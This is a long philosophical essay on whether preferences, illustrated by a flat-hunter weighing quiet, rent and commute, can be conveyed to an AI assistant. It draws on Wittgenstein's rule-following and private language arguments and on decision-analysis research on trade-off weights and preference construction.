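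McDowell uses Wittgenstein to argue that a person's judgements can be consistent even if no formula lies behind them. He says that even someone repeatedly adding 2 relies on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. Moral judgement relies on such a sense more openly, but this doesn't make it arbitrary.

This is a good defence of judgement without a code, but it doesn't show that a code is impossible. Arithmetic also depends on shared practice, and it has excellent rules. The claim that no code is adequate rests on the appeal to experience, which concerns a person's whole outlook on how to live. Choosing a flat is much narrower. A trade-off rate of 10 euros of monthly rent per minute of commute might work for every flat someone ever considers, even if nobody could write rules for how that person treats their friends.

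### When quiet counts against a flat

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distrusts fixed rules for a different reason, which he calls the *holism of reasons*. A consideration that counts in favor of something in one case may be irrelevant, or even count against it, in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of an object that looks red. Normally that is a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. The object's appearance now supports the opposite conclusion, rather than being outweighed by a stronger reason. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour if the aim is to protest against the law.

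Quiet usually counts in favour of a flat. For a drummer who practises at home, though, a quiet building may be worse than one above a busy road, because the neighbours will hear the drumming. A single trade-off rate between quiet and distance would then be wrong in direction as well as amount.

Other features of a situation can affect whether a consideration counts and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience enables the humour to count in favour of making the remark, and an unduly sombre mood strengthens that reason. The reason may be defeated altogether if the remark would also be offensive. Similarly, someone looking for a flat might value a balcony only if it gets some sun, and daytime quiet matters more to someone who works nights.

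Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that none of this rules out moral principles, because the way a consideration changes with context may itself follow a pattern that someone can write down. They point to Kant, who arguably held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when it is consistent with his supreme moral principle, and counts for nothing otherwise. This is still a principle, although it makes the value of happiness depend on context. The drummer could likewise write "quiet counts in favour, except in a building where I'll be practising".

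Dancy answers that principles that happened to hold in such a world would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is, since a principle that follows from the nature of goodness would be no accident. They also argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless the considerations were finite in number and a finite number of features affected them in regular ways. Critics object that people gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles.

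If the generalist's principle lists every exception, the assistant has nothing left to judge, but the drummer has to think of all the exceptions before writing the prompt. A hedged principle is shorter. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest, for example, that "lying is wrong" holds under normal conditions, which may not include a game where deception is part of the fun. "Prefer quiet, other things being equal" covers the drummer in the same way, but the assistant has to notice the drums and realise that other things are not equal. Like Polanyi's maxims, such a principle can be useful even though applying it takes judgement.

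An instruction can be useful without settling every case. The same encyclopedia entry separates principles that explain why something is right from principles that guide action. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market is, but gives an investor little help in deciding what to do. "Have a diversified portfolio" explains less but is better advice. "Prefer quiet over central" is also a guide to action. How many exceptions it needs depends on how much the person's weighting of quiet against a central location changes from one request to the next, which researchers can investigate.

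### How far this counts against prompting

If the example of Wittgenstein's pupil showed that a prompt cannot convey a priority, it would show the same about every other method, including giving examples. The three pairs of flats fitted both readings, just as the numbers up to 1000 fitted both ways of continuing. A thousand more choices would rule out many readings, but some of the remaining ones would still lead to different choices about the next flat. So the argument gives no reason to replace instructions with examples or with training on someone's past behaviour. In practice, combining them often helps, because a sentence can rule out readings that the examples leave open.

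People face the same difficulty when they instruct one another. An estate agent who hears "quiet over central" could misunderstand it in endless ways, yet will usually suggest sensible flats. McDowell notes that such success requires little teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and can then deal with new ones. McDowell attributes this to common human nature and shared forms of life, which let a little instruction change what a person notices.

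Polanyi thought that a learner in this position discovers something the teacher did not manage to tell. Wittgenstein disagrees. He says of someone he teaches by examples and practice, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself". The teacher has no fuller explanation, since he has given the learner every explanation he has. If the learner can't decide between two readings, he can ask, and the teacher should answer.

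All this assumes that the learner shares enough of the practice, and it is disputable whether a language model does.

One reason to think a model understands the word "quiet" is that Wittgenstein judges understanding by what people go on to do. If someone says "now I can go on", others find out whether they were right by watching them continue. By that standard, a model that picks out quiet streets much as people would has understood the word. Its training also gives it many examples, because human writing is full of people applying words, correcting one another and complaining about noisy neighbours. Kripke's sceptical solution likewise requires only that the model's answers agree enough with other people's.

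The case against starts from Wittgenstein's remark that people who share a language agree in "form of life", not merely in opinions. Stanley Cavell, quoted by McDowell, includes in this a shared sense of humour, of what is outrageous, and of what is similar to what else. Some of this agreement comes before language. Most children can learn to look where someone points, whereas cats, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, react to pointing in seemingly random ways. A language model lacks human experiences such as losing a night's sleep to a bin lorry. It may agree with people only in the kinds of case they have written about, just as Wittgenstein's pupil agreed with his teacher up to 1000 and then diverged. It may also be relying on a feature that nobody intended, like the melanoma detector misled by surgical markings.

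The first of these views is more convincing for ordinary words in ordinary situations, because a model can use the judgements people have written down without having lived as they do. The doubts carry more weight in unusual cases, where it is better to test the assistant's choices than to infer from its fluency that it will apply an instruction as people would.

Even if people completely shared a practice, the flat-hunter would still have to convey what they want. Two people can agree about which streets are quiet and still want different amounts of quiet. Neither an estate agent nor a model can work out the 20-minute limit from the meanings of the words. They need to learn it from this person, by asking or by seeing what the person does with a flat like the one in the new pair.

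The rule-following argument therefore shows only that an instruction, however long, does not settle every case by itself. It doesn't show that a person cannot state a weighting unaided, that no words can state it, or that nothing can convey it. A short instruction can still communicate a priority if the assistant applies it to new cases as the person would. When the next flat is 35 minutes further out and all the earlier ones were within 10, the assistant can ask the person how the instruction applies.

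## Private language and the idea of an inner scale

The flat-hunter might reply that asking will not help. An assistant can ask about the flat 35 minutes further out and store the answer, but only the flat-hunter can feel how much quiet matters. On this view, each person weighs quiet against rent or distance on a kind of inner scale that nobody else can read, so no assistant could know how much each matters to them.

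Wittgenstein's private language argument, which follows his remarks on rules, gives a good reason to reject this claim, though it may seem to support it because it is about experiences that only one person can know.

### What a private language would be

In section 243 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language in which a person records inner experiences for their own use. People already do this in ordinary language, but he means a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations. Only the speaker can know these, so another person cannot understand the language.

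A diary in a secret code is not private in this sense because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could in principle decipher it. An unspoken opinion isn't private either. If the flat-hunter secretly dislikes their partner's favourite district, they could say so in one sentence. Wittgenstein also imagines people who only talk to themselves. Their language would not be private, because an explorer who watched and listened to them might manage to translate it.

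Ordinary words for sensations don't form a private language either. Wittgenstein suggests that when a hurt child cries, adults teach the child exclamations, and later sentences, to use instead. The word "pain" is therefore connected from the start with something other people can observe. He says the claim that only I can know whether I am in pain is false in one way and nonsense in another. It is false because other people often do know, and nonsense because "I know I am in pain" seems to mean no more than "I am in pain".

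### The diarist who writes "S"

Section 258 describes someone who wants to keep a diary about a certain sensation. Every day that he has it, he writes "S" in a calendar. He cannot define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation while writing the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A sign means something to the diarist only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to.
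2. "S" has no connection with anything other people could observe, so only the diarist's act of concentration could give it a meaning.
3. The act could do this only by settling which later sensations would count as S.
4. It does not settle this, and neither does anything else except the diarist's later impression that the sensation is the same.
5. So nothing separates correct use from use that seems correct, and "S" means nothing, even to the diarist.

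The diarist will probably reply that he remembers what S was. Wittgenstein compares this with someone who is unsure when a train leaves and pictures a page of the timetable. This can be a real check because the mental image may or may not match the actual timetable. If nothing could make the image right or wrong, consulting it would be like buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports were true.

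The diarist also cannot say that "S" means whatever he is feeling now. His entry could then never be false, so it would not record anything.

### Why the diary fails

Philosophers disagree about why premise 4 is true, and some reject it. For a long time, the usual reading was that the diarist has no criterion of correctness because his memory might mislead him and nobody else can correct it. Critics replied that people also rely on memory to use public words, so the argument would show that nobody can speak any language.

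The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Anthony Kenny with showing that people misread Wittgenstein's private diary passage if they think the diarist must recognise his sensation without error ever after. The diarist has to remember what his sign for the sensation, "S", means. The entry goes further than Kenny and argues that the diarist never defined "S", so there is nothing for him to remember well or badly.

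Wittgenstein says that a lot must already be in place in a language before naming something makes sense. The diarist cannot even claim that "S" names a sensation, because "sensation" is a word of the common language and he would need a justification for using it that everyone could understand. This reading is better because it explains why even a perfect memory would not help him.

Kripke reaches the conclusion faster because his sceptical solution relies on agreement with a community, which rules out a private language. One objection, in the encyclopedia entry, is that this makes the diary superfluous. The community reading also seems to exclude an easily imagined case, a person who grew up alone on an island and invented signs for their own use. The islander is no problem on the reading that the diarist never defined "S", because the islander could use a mark for one kind of fruit and later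 put it on the wrong kind.

Critics also say the argument relies on *verificationism*, the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if someone could check whether it is true. Few philosophers now accept this doctrine. If the argument depends on it, a defender of private language can reply that the diary entries are true or false even though nobody will ever find out which.

A good reply is that a question can have an answer nobody can find. People know what counting hairs involves, so there is an answer to how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning he died. The diarist's problem comes before checking, because he has not settled what would make an entry true. Wittgenstein does give checking a role in section 353, where he says that asking how to verify a statement is one way of asking what it means.

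A defender of private language can still insist that the sensation itself settles what counts as the same sensation. An itch seems recognizable from how it feels, so any later itch would be the same thing again. Someone who shares Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others could argue this way. Wittgenstein's supporters can answer that any two sensations are alike in some respects and different in others, and that concentrating on one sensation does not determine which respect counts. This dispute is still open, but the case of priorities does not depend on it.

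### The manometer and the beetle

In section 270, Wittgenstein gives the diarist's sign a use. Suppose the diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows his blood pressure rising. He can now usefully report the rise without the instrument. His reports would be just as good if he regularly misidentified the sensation, so it makes no difference whether he has recognised it correctly. Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but is only an ornament.

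"S" now has a public meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising", or even just "blood pressure rising".

In section 293, Wittgenstein makes a similar point about a whole community. Everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, it would not be as the name of the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how they used the word.

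Wittgenstein argues that if we treat a word like "pain" as a label for an object that only its owner can inspect, the object becomes irrelevant to what the word means. He thinks we should stop treating the word that way. Readers can easily mistake this argument for a denial that people have sensations.

### Reading the inner scale

According to the claim about priorities, how much quiet matters to the flat-hunter is a fact about something inside them that only they can access, so an assistant cannot learn it. If this were right, a spouse or an old friend could not learn it either.

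Suppose nothing outward could bear on how a flat-hunter weighs quiet against rent. Paying more for a quiet flat would then be no evidence that quiet matters to them, and neither would lying awake, complaining, or moving out after a month above a bar. The flat-hunter would be in the diarist's position. If they felt on Monday that quiet mattered more than rent, and on Friday that it mattered less, nothing would determine whether they had changed their mind or made a mistake. Whatever seemed right to them would be right, so there would be no fact about the weighting for them to be right about or for an assistant to miss.

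If there could be outward evidence of how a person weighs their priorities, someone who saw enough of it could learn the weighting, and in principle so could an assistant. For example, paying 200 euros more for a quiet street would be some evidence that quiet matters to them, and never thinking about noise again after moving in would be some evidence against it. Learning the weighting might take years, and the same choice often fits several weightings, but these are practical difficulties.

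The inner-scale claim is true only if the weighting guides the person's choices yet leaves no trace in anything they do or say. Even someone who thinks the diarist's "S" is meaningful should find this hard to accept. A feeling unconnected to what a person would give up for quiet might exist, but it would not be a personal weighting, and an assistant would not need to know about it to choose a flat.

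Wittgenstein imagines someone who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays a hand on top of his head to prove it. The gesture doesn't state his height because it doesn't measure him against anything else. Similarly, a flat-hunter who puts a hand on their heart and says "quiet matters to me *this* much" hasn't stated how much it matters, because they haven't mentioned anything they would give up for it. Wittgenstein also remarks that "the balance on which impressions are weighed is not the impression of a balance", so an inner scale that gave the flat-hunter only an impression of weight would not weigh anything.

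Trade-offs in euros cannot always show which of two people cares more, so private intensity may still seem to matter when an assistant chooses for both. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay 200 euros a month for a quieter street, but Ana is much richer. Their equal trade-offs do not show that noise bothers them equally. But couples often settle such questions with outward evidence, by noticing who lies awake and who sleeps through the noise.

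There is some truth in "only I can know". Wittgenstein says that someone might use the sentence "Only you can know if you had that intention" to explain how people use the word "intention". Similarly, "only you can say what you want" may be a reminder that a person looking for a flat has the last word on where they live. That authority doesn't prevent anyone else from learning what they want.

Weightings also seem less private than pains. "I'm not sure whether I'm in pain" sounds odd in most situations, but "I'm not sure whether I'd pay 200 euros for a shorter commute" is an ordinary thing to say. People can be wrong about their own weightings and find out from what they later do.

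### Whether a model's words are private

Even if the flat-hunter's words are public, a language model might attach a private meaning of its own to them. In 2020, Lowney, Levy, Meroney and Gayler claimed that their neural-network model could answer the problems raised by the private language argument. In *Language Models and the Private Language Argument*, Galli (2024) replies that their model does not capture the beetle case. He distinguishes a strong from a weak definition of a private language, and argues that Wittgenstein's argument also holds for deep-learning models.

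In an earlier abstract in *Languages Network Models*, Galli (2022) explains that people learn and use words in situations with public features, so nobody could develop linguistic abilities in a private context like that of the beetle. Models that learn language also rely on context. Word2vec, an early system from Google, represents a word using the words that tend to appear around it.

This is a good reason to treat a model's "quiet" as a public word, since the model learned it from text that other people wrote and could correct. It has less to do with personal weightings, because a word's public meaning, such as a dictionary definition, doesn't include how much quiet any particular person wants.

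The numbers inside a model may still look like a private code. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and he defended this view against Wittgenstein with a dilemma. If "private" has a narrow meaning, people can know about inner mental life without introspection. If it has a broad meaning, a computer's internal language counts as private, so private languages exist. *Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?* (Miller, 2021) suggests that deep neural networks weaken this defence.

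A code can be hard to read without being private in the sense of section 243. A model trained on one person's choices may consist of millions of numbers that nobody, including that person, can interpret. But anyone with access to the model can still give it pairs of flats and compare its picks with the person's own.

### Clarinets, coffee and genuine feelings

Wittgenstein thought that people know things they cannot say. In section 78 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he compares knowing how many metres high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. He says that someone who is surprised that a person can know something and be unable to say it is perhaps thinking of a case like the mountain, and certainly not of one like the clarinet.

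Someone looking for a flat may know things of all these sorts. Their maximum rent is like the height of Mont Blanc, since they can state it. What they mean by a "lively" street is more like the meaning of "game", which people can explain with a few examples. The sound of a courtyard they once lived on is like the sound of a clarinet. No description will convey it to someone who has never heard anything similar, but a recording might. The clarinet example therefore supports the view that some things cannot be conveyed in words, but not that they cannot be conveyed at all.

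It also doesn't show that a weighting can't be put into words. Although nobody can describe the sound of a clarinet in words, a person can still write "I'd pay 50 euros a month more not to live below someone practising the clarinet". That sentence states the trade-off, and a reader who knows what a clarinet is will know which sound is meant.

*The Aroma of Coffee* (Mounce, 1989) takes its title from section 610, where Wittgenstein asks why nobody can describe the smell of coffee and whether we lack the words. Wittgenstein then asks where we got the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether we have ever felt the lack of it.

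Most people don't have a detailed vocabulary for describing coffee, because they can order one without it. Professional tasters do, because they need to compare batches. Whether a description is good enough depends on what it is for. If a flat-hunter can't describe the relief of closing the door on a silent flat, an assistant may not need that description to choose between two listings.

In the second part of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses how people judge whether an expression of feeling is genuine. He thinks some people are better at this than others, and that some can learn it through experience, though not by taking a course. Another person can teach them by giving the right tip from time to time. They learn correct judgements rather than a technique. There are rules, but they do not form a system, and only experienced people can apply them properly. The evidence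 for these judgements includes subtle differences of glance, gesture and tone.

These remarks are the best support in Wittgenstein for a limit on what written instructions can convey. Suppose the flat-hunter says that the long commute is "fine, honestly". Their sister may hear at once that it isn't, without being able to write down how she knows. An assistant that receives only the typed words has less to judge from, and no list of rules from the sister would fully compensate for that.

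Yet the same remarks count against the inner scale. If the flat-hunter says the commute is fine and their sister can correctly tell that it isn't, she has learned something about how much the commute matters to them. She learned this from years of evidence that other people could also have noticed. Experiments would be needed to find out whether an assistant could learn as much from messages or recordings.

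### A mood that friends can find

In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes a search for something between the sound of a clarinet and the diarist's "S". Beran, a philosopher at the University of Pardubice, had coined the phrase "melancholic euphoria" for a quality he heard in some of his favourite music. He asked ChatGPT to explain the quality and suggest more songs that had it, giving Stereolab's "Pack Yr Romantic Mind" as an example.

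He learned little from the explanations, which used words like "dreamy" and "ethereal". An early version of ChatGPT suggested Radiohead's "Karma Police", which seemed random to him. A later version named a few songs that he had not mentioned but that were already on his playlist. Its unfamiliar suggestions were usually further off. He rephrased the request several times without finding what he wanted.

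Beran calls this kind of content "borderline-private". He is not sure anyone could define melancholic euphoria, and suspects he might have rejected any description from someone else. His friends can't define it either. But when they play music together, they laugh at one another's bad suggestions, keep trying, and sometimes find a song that everyone agrees is right.

He attributes the difference to trust, by which he means a background attitude in how people treat one another rather than a feeling. Friends assume they can make themselves understood, even when they don't yet know quite what they are talking about. Without that trust, he found himself alone with his impressions. He could tell ChatGPT to press him to be clearer, but he thinks this would leave him no better off, like the person buying extra copies of the newspaper.

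Melancholic euphoria is not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Beran can name a song that has it and reject others that don't, and his friends sometimes find new ones. The songs he accepts and the ones he rejects are outward evidence of what he means. His experience cannot show that trust is why his friends did better than ChatGPT, because they had been to concerts and parties with him, while ChatGPT had little more than a phrase and some examples. It would be fairer to compare his friends with a system that had years of his listening history.

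Beran also suggests that sharing the experience is part of what makes the music melancholic and euphoric. If so, his friends may help form the preference as well as discover it, and less of it existed beforehand for ChatGPT to get right. He describes his example as anecdotal and makes no claim about what chatbots can do. The failures he reports in detail also involved models that are now old.

Beran's paper is more useful as an account of why people give up. Conveying a preference that is hard to put into words can take many wrong suggestions, and Beran enjoyed his friends' wrong suggestions but found ChatGPT's tedious. Someone who stops after three bad suggestions for a song or a flat has given the assistant very little to learn from.

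## What a personal weighting is, in numbers

"Rent matters twice as much as commute" should be easier to convey than melancholic euphoria because it contains a number, but an assistant still has to know what to multiply by two. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out the standard way to specify this in decision analysis, a field that breaks hard choices into parts and puts numbers on them.

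### The additive model

Keeney and Raiffa's simplest model gives every option a score. It converts each attribute, such as rent, to a scale from 0 for the worst level on the list to 1 for the best. It then multiplies each scaled value by a weight and adds the results. For the flats:

score = (weight of rent × scaled rent) + (weight of commute × scaled commute)

The weights add up to 1, and the option with the highest score wins.

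Suppose the flats on the list have rents from 1,000 to 1,400 euros and commutes from 10 to 50 minutes. Flat A, at 1,100 euros, is 300 euros cheaper than the most expensive flat. The range is 400 euros, so its scaled rent is 300/400, or 0.75. Its 40-minute commute is 10 minutes shorter than the longest, and the range is 40 minutes, so its scaled commute is 10/40, or 0.25. Flat B, at 1,300 euros and 20 minutes, gets 0.25 for rent and 0.75 for commute. If the assistant turns "twice as much" into weights of 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for commute, flat A scores 0.583 and flat B scores 0.417.

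Now someone adds a flat at 2,200 euros with a 30-minute commute. It ranks last, with a score of 0.167. But the gap between the lowest and highest rents is now 1,200 euros, so the 200-euro difference between flats A and B counts for less, and flat B ranks first.

| Rents on the list | Score of flat A | Score of flat B | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,400 euros | 0.583 | 0.417 | 5 euros |
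| 1,000 to 2,200 euros | 0.694 | 0.750 | 15 euros |

This happens because a weight in this model is the value of moving from the worst level on the list to the best. With weights of 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for commute, the full range of rents counts twice as much as the full 40-minute range of commutes, so it is worth 80 minutes. Rents span 400 euros on the first list, which makes a minute worth 5 euros, and 1,200 euros on the second, which makes it worth 15. Flat B costs 200 euros more than flat A and saves 20 minutes, so it suits anyone who would pay more than 10 euros for each minute saved.

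"Twice as much" therefore has no fixed meaning until the reader knows the ranges, but a trade-off rate has a fixed meaning without them. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. That amount doesn't depend on what else is on the list. A flat-hunter who would pay up to 5 euros a month for each minute saved should prefer flat A to flat B on both lists. To express this with weights on the second list, they would have to write that rent matters six times as much.

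### When adding up is legitimate

Adding up scores makes sense only if the attributes don't interfere with one another. Keeney and Raiffa's main condition is *mutual preferential independence*, which requires that when two options match on some attributes, the levels at which they match don't affect which option the person prefers.

Suppose a flat-hunter always gets a seat on one train line but has to stand on another. They might pay 4 euros to avoid a minute of sitting and 12 to avoid a minute of standing. Their choice between a cheap flat and a near one then depends on which line the flats are on, so the condition fails. They can fix this by treating seated and standing minutes as separate attributes, each with its own weight.

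In a dialogue in Smith and Dyer's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence ensures additivity, and Dyer agrees that it does. But this holds only for three or more attributes. With just rent and commute, the condition requires little more than that lower rent and a shorter commute are always better.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, also require *difference independence*, which matters more here. A person's preference for a 20-minute commute over a 40-minute one must be equally strong in a cheap flat and an expensive one. Anyone who thinks, as Dancy does, that reasons shift with context will expect such conditions to fail fairly often, but they can be tested. Sun and colleagues had people adjust two flats until they liked them equally, then improved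 a third attribute in both and asked whether they still liked them equally.

The scales can be curved. To find the shape of the scale for rent, Sun and colleagues asked people to split a drop in rent from 1,500 to 600 euros into two parts, each worth the same increase in commute. Someone who splits it at 1,200 euros values the first 300 euros off as much as the next 600. That person has no single rate in euros per minute, because an extra 100 euros matters more to them when the rent is already high. They can still tell an assistant what they would pay for a shorter commute at a particular rent, such as "around 1,200 euros, I'd pay 8 euros a minute to get from 40 minutes down to 20".

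### Asking about the range

Decision analysts have two standard ways of making people think about the range instead of importance in general.

*Swing weighting* starts from an imaginary flat with the worst level of every attribute, here a rent of 1,400 euros and a commute of 50 minutes. The flat-hunter chooses which one attribute they would move to its best level. If they choose rent, the drop from 1,400 to 1,000 euros gets 100 points, and they rate the drop from 50 to 10 minutes against it. If they give the shorter commute 50 points, the weights are 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for the commute. If a flat at 2,200 euros is added to the list, the drop in rent becomes three times as large, so the points for the commute should fall to about 17.

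A *trade-off question* asks someone what would make two options equally good, without asking them how important anything is. Suppose one flat costs 1,400 euros and is 10 minutes away, and another is 50 minutes away. At what rent would the second be just as good? Someone who answers "1,200 euros" values 40 minutes at 200 euros, or 5 euros a minute. On the longer list, where the first flat would cost 2,200 euros, the same person should answer "2,000 euros".

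People adjust their weights to the range much less than the model requires. In von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), participants weighted the same attributes over different ranges. They adjusted too little under both methods tested, and asking them directly for ratios did worse than estimating the weights by regression. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports these results on an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none. The values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

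In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) ran two experiments comparing direct ratings of importance with swing weights and trade-off questions. According to Monat, direct ratings scored 0.12 on the index, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account when a question makes them compare differences across attributes. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later found the same order, with swing and trade-off weights much more sensitive to range than direct ratios. Swing weights and trade-off questions therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. Fischer also found that trade-off questions gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did.

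### What people mean by "twice as important"

People who ignore the range may not be making a mistake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, examined the complaint that importance weights don't respond to the options on offer. According to Monat, they concluded that people judge importance by the levels they consider plausible in general. A flat-hunter who still says "twice as much" after seeing the flat at 2,200 euros may have been thinking of ordinary rents and commutes all along. If so, the assistant was wrong to reinterpret their words to fit a new list.

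Monat wants decision analysts to work with this habit. He would ask the person which levels would be excellent and terrible, whether or not any option reaches them, and use those levels as the ends of the scale. Suppose the flat-hunter says that a rent of 900 euros would be excellent and 1,500 terrible, and that for the commute the levels are 10 and 60 minutes. If rent matters "twice as much" as the commute, 600 euros are now worth 100 minutes, or 6 euros a minute, and new listings don't change that rate.

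Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at his university, using three cars priced within 200 dollars of one another. The Accord was the most expensive but better in every other way. His method ranked it first for everyone, and swing weighting ranked it first for 41 of them. But swing weighting also ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn for six people, while his method did so for none, although the Saturn cost only 100 dollars more and had better mileage and styling.

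These results favour Monat's method less than they seem to. He chose cases where he expected swing weighting to do badly, and a buyer who would rather save 100 dollars is not obviously wrong. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also tried weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better. Monat replies that they never asked people for their own extremes, but he admits that nobody has yet shown that people have such ranges in mind. Someone writing a prompt can still easily add the two extremes or give the trade-off rate itself.

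### The question can shift the answer

Even the rate depends somewhat on how the question is asked. Sun and colleagues gave 336 people in six European countries an imaginary choice of apartment. Rents ran from 600 to 1,500 euros, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres, and the distance to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. Most people ranked rent first.

Each person answered some trade-off questions that used their most important attribute as the yardstick and some that used their least important. A consistent person would get the same weights both ways. On average, the attribute ranked in the middle got a weight of 0.272 with the first yardstick and 0.331 with the second. The paper attributes the difference to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of whatever they are adjusting and don't move far enough from it.

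Participant 64, for example, ranked rent first and commute second. The commute got a weight of 0.250 when the criteria were compared with rent, and 0.286 when they were compared with distance to the shops. For some people the gap was far larger. When the researchers ranked simulated apartments with each set of weights, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Combining both kinds of comparison gave weights in between.

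The full method includes a step in which people see that their answers conflict and can revise them. The experiment left out this step, so it shows how far apart first answers can be. An assistant that notices a conflict could point it out.

People also tend to give an objective more total weight when it is divided into more parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, where people weighted sets of three objectives described with three to six attributes. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that every experiment they reviewed on this effect found some difference between split and unsplit weights, and that the effect has appeared even among people told to avoid it.

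*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start by giving every attribute the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the flat-hunter's considered weights are 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for commute, but they adjust only halfway. With two headings, rent starts at 50% and ends at about 58%. If the assistant's form splits the commute into minutes, changes and crowding, rent is one of four headings, so it starts at 25% and ends at about 46%. The commute now outweighs rent because the form splits it into three headings.

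Individuals vary more than this example suggests. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe any one person. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. One reason it gives is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel about them. Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* adds that people tend to stick to the numbers a method suggests to them. If so, someone who says "twice as much" may mean only "more" and have picked a convenient round number.

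Most of these experiments used students and imaginary decisions. Marttunen and colleagues therefore looked at 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found that the structure of the list could also affect these weights substantially, but found no general tendency towards equal weights. They also cite research on important personal decisions, such as choosing a house, where people put a lot of weight on a few things and very little on the rest.

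### Whether the weighting exists before anyone asks

All these methods assume that the person already has a weighting that a good question can bring out. Experiments with bets gave psychologists reason to doubt this assumption.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. The two are worth almost the same on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called a *preference reversal*. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

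The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the earlier experiments were flawed. In 1979 they listed 13 possible explanations for the results and designed their own experiments to rule out as many as they could. Even when real money was at stake, people who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one about 70% of the time.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar gap in 1988 with a choice more like the one between the flats. One road safety programme would cost 55 million dollars and leave 500 casualties a year. Another would cost 12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose between them picked the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make them equally good. Only 4% gave an amount that implied a preference for the safer programme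 at the original costs.

One assistant might ask the flat-hunter how many euros a minute is worth, while another shows them pairs of flats and asks them to choose one from each. The two assistants could get different rates, and there would be no obvious reason to treat either rate as the real one.

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than recalling existing ones. Sun and colleagues accept this and see it as an opportunity, because a procedure that helps someone form a weighting can also help them form it more carefully. If the flat-hunter had no rate until the assistant asked for one, they could not have stated it earlier because it did not exist yet, not because it was impossible to put into words.

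Consistent answers don't prove that a preference was there beforehand. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked how much they would really pay. Students with high digits offered more, yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Later studies have generally found smaller effects. Still, a flat-hunter could arrive at 8 euros a minute because of a figure the assistant happened to mention, and then apply it consistently to every flat.

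### Preferences that people discover

Plott later argued that people do have stable preferences, but discover them through practice and feedback. On this view, the reversals show what people do when a task is new to them. A 1996 experiment by James Cox and Grether gave this view some support. People priced bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their prices mostly agreed with their choices.

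John List found something similar in 2003 among people who trade sports cards. He gave them one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. About half should accept if owning an item makes no difference to how much they like it. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors swapped, compared with about 45% of the dealers.

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that people's bids in repeated auctions tend to move towards the last price they saw. Bids may therefore become consistent because people are copying the market price, in which case practice has shaped their preferences instead of uncovering them.

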